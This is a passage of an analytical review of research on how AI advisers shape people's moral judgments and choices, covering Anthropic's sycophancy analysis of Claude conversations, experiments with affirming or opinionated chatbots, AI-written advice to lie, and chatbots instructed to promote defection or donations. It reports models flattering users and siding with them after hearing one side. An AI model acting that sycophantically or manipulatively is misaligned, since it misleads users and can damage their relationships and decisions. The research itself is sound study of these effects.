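Developers can look at the conversations directly. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports Anthropic's automated analysis of a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6%, someone asked what they should do in their own life. Counting each user once left roughly 38,000 of these conversations, of which 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, but many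 moral questions probably arise under other headings, as the unpaid debt would.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations for sycophancy, which included failing to push back and giving more praise than was deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but the rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up about an eighth of the total but a third of the sycophantic ones. A common problem was Claude agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

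The 9% is consistent with the much higher rates in audits. Someone who asks which job to take may have done nothing that deserves criticism, whereas the Reddit audits select people who have. Anthropic also used one Claude model to grade others, and people checked only a small subset, so the grader may have missed replies that an outsider would call sycophantic.

Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. This correlation doesn't show that pushback caused the sycophancy, because users may be more likely to argue about topics on which Claude is already inclined to be sycophantic.

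Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that included this kind of pressure. Researchers tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved in other areas too. Other parts of the training had changed, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the invented conversations caused the improvement.

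Less agreement isn't always the right goal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI can disempower its users, flags conversations for possible "value judgment distortion". The warning signs include an AI giving confident moral verdicts when it could have helped the user clarify their own values, and making overconfident judgments of anyone's character. An assistant that flatly told the man he was being dishonest would do well on a test of frankness but could be flagged in this study. If it instead asked him what he thinks he owes his friend, it would avoid that problem, but he might never hear a clear objection.

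Conversation logs also don't record what users do afterwards. The man might thank the assistant for urging him to pay and then not pay, or get its approval for waiting and pay the next morning because his friend rang. Anthropic notes that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. In its sample, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional, any of which could have influenced what they did. The company suggests interviewing users afterwards, which would help, but people who never paid a debt might not want to say so.

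## Experiments on how AI advice changes moral judgment

An audit can show that an assistant tends to side with its users, but not whether the users believe it. To test this, researchers randomly assign people different advice and compare their judgments afterwards. People usually move towards the advice, but it is less clear why. Most of these experiments also can't show how the same people would have judged if they had thought about the question alone.

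### Hearing that you were right

Cheng and colleagues followed their audit of AI models with three preregistered experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They also rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

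In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with an AI model in an eight-round live chat. Some chatted with a model that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest with one that disapproved.

These are the differences between people who received affirming and disapproving replies, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
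|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Differences in points are easier to interpret than percentages, which depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. In the live chat, people who received disapproval rated their feeling of being in the right at about 4.2, and people who received affirmation rated it at about 5.2. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same gap would have been an increase of 33% instead of 25%.

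The live chat is the best evidence about ordinary use, and its effects were the smallest. People probably have firmer views of a conflict they have lived through than of one they have just read about. Half a point less willingness to repair is still a noticeable effect for one short conversation.

Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. In these letters, 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. This analysis was exploratory, and writing an apology in a study is easier than delivering one. But a letter is closer to actual behaviour than a rating, and it doesn't depend on how people use a seven-point scale.

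In another exploratory analysis, the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain the effect. An assistant that reassures the man about his £300 debt may never mention what his friend thinks of the arrangement, so he has nothing new to weigh against his own version.

### Trusting the model that agrees

Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues argue that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy, especially if they train models on users' immediate ratings. But the experiments measured whether participants intended to return, not whether they did, and people might value an assistant less if they later lost a friendship because of its advice.

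Many participants described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the label, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. An appearance of neutrality may make flattery more convincing. But the researchers measured this opinion and didn't control it, so people may instead have judged the adviser objective because they had already accepted its verdict.

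Knowing that the advice came from an AI did not detectably reduce its influence. All the replies came from AI models, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the adviser more, rating its integrity about 1.1 points higher, but the label had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference to those judgments either. A notice saying "this advice is AI-generated" might therefore lower users' trust in the assistant without making its advice less influential.

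### The missing comparison

All three experiments compared affirmation with disapproval. None included a group that received neutral advice or no advice, which limits what they can show about the effect of using an assistant.

If people who thought about their conflict alone would have rated themselves 4.2, then affirmation raised the rating by a point and criticism had no effect. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, then affirmation had no effect and criticism lowered the rating by a point. The published results fit both cases. In the second case, an agreeable chatbot does no harm compared with thinking alone, although it misses a chance to do some good.

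Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This difficulty also suggests that making assistants non-committal may not solve sycophancy. A group that received no reply would have avoided the problem. The experiments show that an assistant's verdict matters, but without such a group they can't show that consulting an assistant is worse than thinking alone.

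A further limitation of the live chat is that nobody had judged whether the participants were in the wrong in their own conflicts, whereas Reddit users had at least judged the writer to be in the wrong in the imagined ones. The model was randomly assigned to take a participant's side or not, and some participants may have deserved its support. The man with the debt would probably be better off with the disapproving model, but a woman whose former partner keeps demanding money she never borrowed would be better off feeling more in the right and less willing to apologise.

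### Do people follow reasons or defer?

An adviser's verdict can change someone's mind because the reasons behind it are convincing, or because the person takes the adviser's word for it. Philosophers call the second deference. The difference matters because an AI assistant can hardly improve people's reasoning if they ignore its reasons.

To separate the effect of advice from the effect of the reasons given for it, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) removed the reasons in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. In May 2023, they showed people an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, then asked whether it was right to push the stranger in the footbridge dilemma. ChatGPT's answers had been inconsistent at the time, so the researchers could use one genuine answer in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and another against it. The same team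 had found this inconsistency in an earlier study with 767 participants, summarised in bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*.

Some participants read the full answer. For others, the researchers deleted the argument and left only the recommendation. They also told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". These are the shares who then said that pushing the stranger was right:

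| Named source and type of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29, on a scale from 0 to 6), but the argument had no detectable effect on whether they followed it.

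The advice probably influenced people less than these figures suggest. The analysis includes only the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the recommendation. The researchers had preregistered this rule, but it tends to remove people whom the advice didn't affect, because those who paid no attention to it were more likely to fail the questions. The experiment also had no group without advice. The published version, *Justification optional*, has a more cautious title, which says only that ChatGPT's advice "can still influence" judgments.

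Krügel and colleagues think that people find moral dilemmas so uncomfortable that they accept any advice that offers a way out, then rationalize following it. Their evidence is that, among people who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than those who believed it came from a moral adviser, but rated the same reasoned advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT group couldn't justify their choice by the adviser's authority, so they exaggerated the quality of its argument.

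This is possible, but the data don't establish it. Many people in early 2023 expected little from a chatbot, and a coherent paragraph about ethics may simply have impressed them. Krügel and colleagues reply that the advice could have seemed more plausible beforehand only if random assignment had failed. But the label "ChatGPT" could have changed how plausible the advice seemed even if random assignment worked perfectly.

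### Sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday moral conflicts rather than rare ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 for it online. Participants in the UK answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one).

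In the first of three experiments, 189 people read advice from GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Some believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to their answers.

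The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record mattered. After answering a dilemma, 490 people asked "AdviceAI" questions of their own. It gave half the participants sensible answers and the other half useless ones. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then received the same sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma and answered it again.

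Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI had previously been useful or ridiculous. Generous advice moved them about 6 points towards generosity if it had been useful and 11 if it had been ridiculous, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose this experiment's two dilemmas partly because advice about them had worked in the first experiment, so the effects may be larger than usual.

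The third experiment, with 663 people, changed the reasons instead. AdviceAI now always recommended the selfish option, in one of three ways:

| Advice to choose the selfish option | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| With sensible reasons | About 10 points more selfish |
| With no reasons, only a neutral summary of the situation | 7 points more selfish |
| With absurd reasons | 7 points more generous |

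(The first figure follows from the published averages.)

The absurd reasons, which included a claim that laptops can become sentient and a prediction by mythical squirrels, pushed people away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this effect, so the finding needs to be replicated. The difference between sensible reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation that "seems good enough" and look more closely only if something is obviously wrong with it.

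The two teams agree that giving reasons for advice adds little, but they disagree about how well people tell good advice from bad. Krügel and colleagues say that people welcome advice whether or not it is well founded. Responses to the absurd squirrel advice in the experiment by Landes and colleagues suggest that people at least notice nonsense. Krügel and colleagues never tested absurd advice, so only the conclusions conflict. The more careful conclusion of Landes and colleagues fits both sets of results.

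Even that conclusion may be too strong. The neutral summary reminded people that they could get $300 instead of $200, which is the main reason to choose the selfish option. In the footbridge dilemma, participants already know that pushing the man would save five people. Those who received a bare recommendation could have thought of the obvious argument themselves and been convinced by it, which would be reasoning rather than deference. A better test would use reasons that people are unlikely to think of on their own.

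The third experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from reasons. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers, or about 8 points on the slider. Advice with sensible reasons seems to have moved people about 3 points further than advice without reasons. If that difference is real, reasons accounted for nearly a third of the change.

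Participants' self-reports don't settle the question. Those who read sensible reasons were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink, although their answers had not moved detectably further. Whichever version they had read, participants tended to say they would have given the same answer without AdviceAI.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation with four studies, again found that AI and human advice had similar effects. People often abandoned a decision when the advice opposed it, and were more likely to do so if they found the advice helpful. When an AI and a human adviser disagreed, people chose based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not on which adviser gave it. This leaves more room for judgment than simple deference does. However, people may call advice helpful because they have followed it, which is the kind of rationalization Krügel and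 colleagues describe.

Wolff also found that advice to sacrifice someone for the greater good had little effect in dilemmas about killing, whereas advice against it reliably swayed participants. Krügel and colleagues' participants seem to have followed advice in both directions, but it is hard to be sure because all of them received advice.

### An experiment in which reasons mattered

A study of conformity found that reasons mattered much more. In Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 165 people in Russia answered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. The other participants first heard an answer that conflicted with common moral views on 12 of the dilemmas. One group heard it from six other people on a video call, who were all working for the researchers. Two groups heard it from a synthetic voice that they believed belonged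 to an autonomous AI. The voice gave one of these groups only a verdict, and gave the other a verdict with a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

When the AI gave reasons, people agreed with it considerably more (by 0.80 standard deviations) and conformed to it about as much as to the unanimous human group. With only 41 or 42 people in each condition, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the human group.

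Participants answered aloud and wrote their answer on a private form. In the group with human company, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group with the reasoning AI. People apparently went along with the other humans to avoid disapproval while keeping their own opinion, whereas those who agreed with the AI also did so in private. If that result holds up, an AI's influence is harder to notice than group pressure but may change people's own opinions more. However, the researchers would read the written answers, so they were not entirely private, and some people may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said.

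This study is hard to reconcile with the other two. Perhaps people need reasons only when a recommendation seems wrong. In interviews, participants who had heard bare verdicts called the AI a "soulless machine" or said it needed more training, while some of those who had heard reasons credited it with a good knowledge of ethics. This fits the idea that people accept advice unless they see a warning sign. But pushing a man off a bridge also seems wrong to most people, and 77% of Krügel and colleagues' participants accepted ChatGPT's bare recommendation to do it. Hearing a dozen strange verdicts in a row might make people more suspicious than hearing one, but AdviceAI's record of nonsense made no detectable difference.

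For now, the two larger experiments deserve more weight. Venerina and colleagues had a small sample and describe their scoring confusingly. They report taking the reference answers from the control group, but then treat answers close to these as a sign of conformity, when they would normally be a sign of independence.

### Do the changes last?

If people mostly defer to the AI, their judgments might soon revert, because they have gained no new understanding. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found were short-lived, but they didn't follow up with participants. Two other teams did, and both reported changes that lasted at least two weeks.

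In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change their rating of four of the acts without telling them it was doing so, and for the other four it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

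| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The reported effect sizes are very large, but they depend on the method of calculation. For stricter judgments after two weeks, Teng and colleagues report an effect of 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract and 2.269 in the text. The change was about 1.5 points, and the standard deviation between people was about 1.6, so the usual method gives an effect of about 0.95. That is still large, but it comes from only 26 people. Teng and colleagues also say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was far from statistically significant.

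A more serious problem is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate again, even without advice (regression to the mean), because some of them partly reflected a passing mood or a slip.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by looking at acts that participants had rated high or low before a neutral conversation. Those ratings hardly moved within the session, so regression doesn't explain the immediate change. But after two weeks the high ratings had also fallen significantly, even though no chatbot had argued about them, so regression could explain at least some of the apparently lasting effect.

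Discussion itself might also have made people more moderate. Anyone who spends five minutes on why a manager promoted a relative is likely to think of arguments on each side. The neutral conversations didn't mention the acts, so they don't control for this. A chatbot that sometimes argued for a more extreme rating would have been a much better test of persuasion.

The conversations had less effect on participants' ratings of how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot's overall effect on these ratings was small and had disappeared after two weeks. Someone could come to see the manager's favouritism as less immoral and still want the same penalty.

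### Assistants with a moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the better evidence of lasting change in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed GPT-4o to reason either as a deontologist, who puts moral rules first, or as a utilitarian, who tries to produce the most overall welfare. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions of GPT-4o and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone.

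In ten of the dilemmas, the harm would do more good than damage, so the two outlooks disagree. In the other ten it wouldn't, so both outlooks reject it. Researchers can use the two sets to calculate separate scores for each person:

Utilitarian score (U) = share of unjustified harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected

Deontological score = share of beneficial harms rejected ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and six of the ten beneficial ones. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her deontological score is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If the utilitarian model persuades her to accept three more of the beneficial harms, her utilitarian score rises to 0.6 and her deontological score falls to 0.75. Someone who accepts every harm scores zero on both, so indifference to harm isn't mistaken for concern about the greater good, as it can be in a single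 footbridge dilemma.

Each model shifted people towards its own outlook. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Measured from people's starting points, about 72% of the deontological group's shift and 81% of the utilitarian group's shift remained.

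Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. They may have, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so people may have just remembered their answers. New dilemmas would have shown whether they had adopted a principle or only a set of answers. The conversations were also long, with about 49 exchanges per person, so the result is little evidence of how a quick question to a chatbot would affect people. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 didn't complete all three stages.

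The second experiment had the control group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Some of its 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the two models, and the rest judged them alone. Those who talked to the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological score and 0.75 lower on the utilitarian score than those who worked alone. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on deontological scores. The experiment didn't follow participants up, but it is good evidence that talking to an opinionated assistant can lead people to judgments they wouldn't have reached by themselves.

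Whether those judgments were better depends on which moral theory is right. An ordinary assistant may not have the same effect, because these models consistently produced arguments for a single outlook, which most users don't ask for.

Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and the torture of terrorists, none of which they had discussed with the model. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological model, by making people more deontological, reduced their intention to vote for each policy by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the utilitarian model. These indirect estimates combine the model's effect on people's scores with the relationship between those scores and people's opinions of the policies. People who dislike breaking moral rules may oppose such policies for other reasons,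 such as religion, so changing their answers to 20 dilemmas might not change their votes.

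## Experiments with AI advisers when real money is at stake

People lose nothing by changing their answer to a dilemma, but the man with the debt will be £300 poorer if he pays. Several experiments have tested AI advice on decisions that affected how much money participants took home. In one, an ordinary chatbot made no detectable difference to how much people gave to charity, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. AI systems that researchers set up to promote a particular choice have often had large effects, both good and bad.

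### Dividing a £97 prize

The closest test so far is an experiment by Maier and colleagues in which 423 people decided how to split a £97 prize with a charity. Before deciding, 144 of them discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and 150 discussed it with another participant. The rest decided alone. The chatbot received a description of the decision and instructions to stay on topic, but no instruction to encourage generosity.

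| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant.

The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote 65. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. These figures include implicit affirmation, such as advice that took the plan for granted, so they aren't comparable with the action endorsement rates in audits. Human advisers openly challenged the user's plan in 3% of conversations, and the chatbot never did. Participants noticed that the chatbot was more agreeable but don't seem to have minded, since those who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative.

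The chatbot also suggested much smaller donations than the same model chose when no user was involved. When Maier and colleagues asked the model for a decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 runs. In conversation, it suggested an amount to 64% of users, and the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model adjusted to each user's point of view. Both kinds of adviser had also read an example in which someone donates £47, which may have made their suggestions more similar. Either way, the answer a model gives to a moral question on its own can differ greatly from the advice it gives someone who already has a preference.

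An agreeable adviser may not change how much people give. Someone who plans to give £20 and hears that this is a thoughtful choice will probably still give £20. The affirmation could have made people more comfortable about keeping the rest, but there was no clear sign of this. On average, people rated their confidence in the decision at 83 with either kind of adviser and 79 without one, which was not a significant difference.

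The prize is also a fairly mild test of rationalization, because people need little excuse to keep it. An AI adviser's agreement might matter more to someone who owes money and suspects he should pay it.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The confidence intervals make it possible to estimate how sensitive the experiment was. Each interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, so the standard errors are

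- with the chatbot, (29.7 − 21.9) ÷ 3.92 = £1.99
- with no adviser, (34.5 − 26.2) ÷ 3.92 = £2.12

The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(1.99² + 2.12²) = £2.91.

Multiplying this by 2.8, as for the cooperation experiments, gives about £8 as the smallest effect the researchers could reliably detect. That is more than a quarter of what people gave when they decided alone.

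The actual gap was £4.60, with the chatbot group giving less, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more. The results are therefore compatible with no effect and with a one-third drop in donations. Detecting a £4.60 gap reliably would have required roughly 430 people in each group, about three times as many as the study had. In the study's own additional analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot made no difference as if it made one, which is weak evidence for no effect.

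The comparison between the two kinds of adviser is more precise because everyone in those groups stated a preference before the conversation, and that preference accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in final donations. Adjusting for it reduces the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect from nearly £8 to a little over £4, and donations in the two groups still didn't differ significantly. People who decided alone never stated a first preference, so the researchers couldn't make the same adjustment for them. Stating a preference might also have made people reluctant to abandon it, which would make any advice look less influential.

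Two of the 144 chatbot users gave £96 and £73 less than they had first planned, which lowered their group's average by about £1.20. The conversation may have changed their minds, or they may have made a mistake in one of their answers. If AI advice has large effects on a few people and none on the rest, those effects will be hard to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size.

The human comparison has a weakness too, since only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. The researchers repeated the main analyses with only those people and got the same result for donations.

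### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested advice that openly encouraged honesty or dishonesty. The researchers paid 367 people to write short texts giving one kind of advice or the other for a die-roll task. They then trained GPT-J, an early and fairly small language model, to write similar ones. Another 1,817 people read one text or none before doing the task. Each point was worth 50p, so a six was worth £3, but only one participant in ten received the money.

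These are the results for people who didn't know whether a human or an AI had written their advice:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest, written by AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Lie, written by AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Lie, written by a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

Honest reports would average about 3.5, so people who received no advice exaggerated by about 0.48 points. AI-written advice to lie more than doubled this to 1.09 points, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. The experiment shows that encouraging people to lie works better than encouraging them to be honest. Honest advice may still help a little, since the confidence interval for the AI-written version includes reductions of up to 0.28 points, more than half of the exaggeration seen without advice.

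One explanation is that people already know the case for honesty, so reading it again adds nothing, while advice to lie gives them a new excuse, which would resemble moral wiggle room. Among participants who knew who had written the advice, those who read advice to lie rated exaggerating as more justifiable than those who read honest advice (41 against 28 out of 100), and also as more common. But they gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Participants also received the advice from the researchers, who might have seemed to be giving them permission to lie.

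Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie didn't make them more honest. They reported 4.61 on average when they knew and 4.59 when they didn't. They also accepted most of the responsibility for their reports, with an average rating of 28 on a scale from 0 (they were fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). So people can apparently use advice as an excuse without believing that the adviser is mainly to blame.

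A current assistant would probably not urge someone to lie for £3, and people usually have a conversation with an assistant rather than read a single paragraph from it. The results are more relevant to users who ask for help justifying something dishonest and get it.

### Human and chatbot advice in economic games

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, compared advice from a chatbot with advice from earlier players in a dictator game, a two-player public goods game and a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, each player could take a guaranteed 50 cents or cooperate, which paid $1 if the other player did too and nothing otherwise. Cooperating in this game takes trust but not self-sacrifice, because both players earn the most when both cooperate.

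Both kinds of advice made people more prosocial, but human advice had a larger effect. It made people 14% more likely to cooperate in the stag hunt, and increased contributions to the public good by 19% and giving in the dictator game by 8%. Players also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it. In contrast, participants in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues rated the chatbot's advice much more highly.

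The content of the advice might explain the difference. Human advisers gave more specific advice and referred more to social norms, while the chatbot guided players through the reasoning and discussed risk and strategy. Discussing a choice as a matter of strategy could suggest that it is sensible to look after oneself, as the instruction to "use your brain" may have done in earlier experiments on cooperation.

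But some of the difference may come from the players rather than the advice. According to Babin and Chauhan's 2024 appendix to *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, players in at least one version of the experiment chose which kind of advice to receive. If cooperative people are more interested in what another person thinks, the players who chose human advice would have given more anyway. The stakes were also small, with a maximum bonus of $1.50.

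### AI systems that ask for donations

Persuasion has produced much larger effects on giving than ordinary advice has. In the donation experiment from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It had to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Other participants talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. A comparison group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

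Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give than the fundraisers did, and also obtained larger gifts from those who gave. This doesn't seem to have made people more generous in general, since neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

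An increase of 21.3 percentage points would have been worth more than £20 in the £97 experiment. Maier and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, so their result is good evidence that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't increase giving as much as deliberate persuasion does. The comparison is rough, because people may give away a share of a £1 bonus more easily than the same share of a larger prize.

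People who are persuaded by AI haven't necessarily reasoned better. In the same paper's experiments on political attitudes, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their opinions than the number of accurate claims. AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when the researchers restricted it to short messages at human speed. Those experiments didn't measure donations, but they suggest AI can persuade by supplying more claims than people can easily check.

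Single written appeals have smaller effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short social media posts for different cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by humans. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

| Human writers | Average share of bonus for an AI-written post | Average share for a human-written post |
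|---|---|---|
| Students trained in behavioural science (658 participants) | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Members of the public competing for a $10 prize (642 participants) | 13.3% | 10.5% |

The differences were statistically significant but amounted to less than a third of a cent per post. All six charities were competing for the same 10 cents, so a better appeal could win money from another charity without increasing the total. The experiments also had no comparison group that decided without seeing appeals. The results show that AI can write slightly more effective appeals than these people, but not that its appeals make anyone give more overall.

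### Does the instruction explain the difference?

Claude and ChatGPT received different instructions in the two main donation experiments, but the charities, sums of money and models also differed. A better test changes only the instruction and keeps the model and decision the same. *AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024) describes such an experiment, in which 500 people played a prisoner's dilemma once with another person.

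Each player earned 50p if both cooperated and 20p if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 70p and the cooperator 10p. Most participants first had four minutes to talk to GPT-4o, which had instructions to promote either cooperation or defection. Only some of them knew which choice it was promoting, but all of them knew that the other player had access to the same chatbot.

The presentation's statistical model implies these rates of cooperation:

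| Chatbot's instruction | Players didn't know the instruction | Players knew the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Promote cooperation | 79% | 90% |
| Promote defection | 54% | 26% |

Among people who played without a chatbot, 79% cooperated. The instruction therefore made a difference of 25 percentage points when players didn't know about it and 64 points when they did. This is good evidence that whoever writes an AI adviser's instructions can change how its users treat other people.

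The chatbot may have had more influence on people who knew it was biased because they also knew that the other player had the same chatbot and knew its bias. They could reasonably expect the other player to defect after talking to a chatbot that promoted defection, and most participants said they would cooperate only if the other player did. Knowing about the bias might have little effect, or make people more sceptical, when the decision doesn't depend on what someone else will do.

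The chatbot that promoted defection was also right that defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Some people who would have cooperated out of habit may not have noticed this until the chatbot told them, which would fit the social heuristics hypothesis. But the chatbot also changed players' predictions of what the other person would do, so the experiment can't show how much of its influence came from those predictions and how much from pointing out the higher payoff.

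The instruction alone doesn't explain the results. The chatbot that promoted cooperation had no effect on players who didn't know its aim, perhaps because most of them were going to cooperate anyway. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect in the die-roll experiment either, although people there had plenty of room to become more honest. But AI can also push people towards generosity, since Claude persuaded people to give money away.

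New information could be part of the explanation. People already know that lying is wrong, but they may not know what a small donation can achieve. But the chatbot in the £97 experiment also shared facts about the charity, more often than human advisers did. The difference may be that that chatbot then accepted whatever the user wanted to do, while Claude kept asking for a donation. Participants who talked to Claude were more likely than those who talked to the fundraisers to say their partner had helped them make a plan to give or built up their commitment in steps.

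No experiment has yet settled this by comparing how people make the same decision with a chatbot instructed to be neutral, with the same chatbot instructed to persuade, and without a chatbot. Aharon and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, so their results can't show what GPT-4o would have recommended if they had simply let it answer.

### Handing part of the decision to an AI

People can also use AI to feel less responsible for a choice without asking it for any reasons. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls, for up to 6 cents each, or to have a machine report them. These are the shares who were fully honest:

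| Who reported the rolls | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following the participant's explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. They set the machine's goal on a dial with seven positions, and presumably only one counted as fully honest, so the 15% figure may make them look less honest than they were. But the main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

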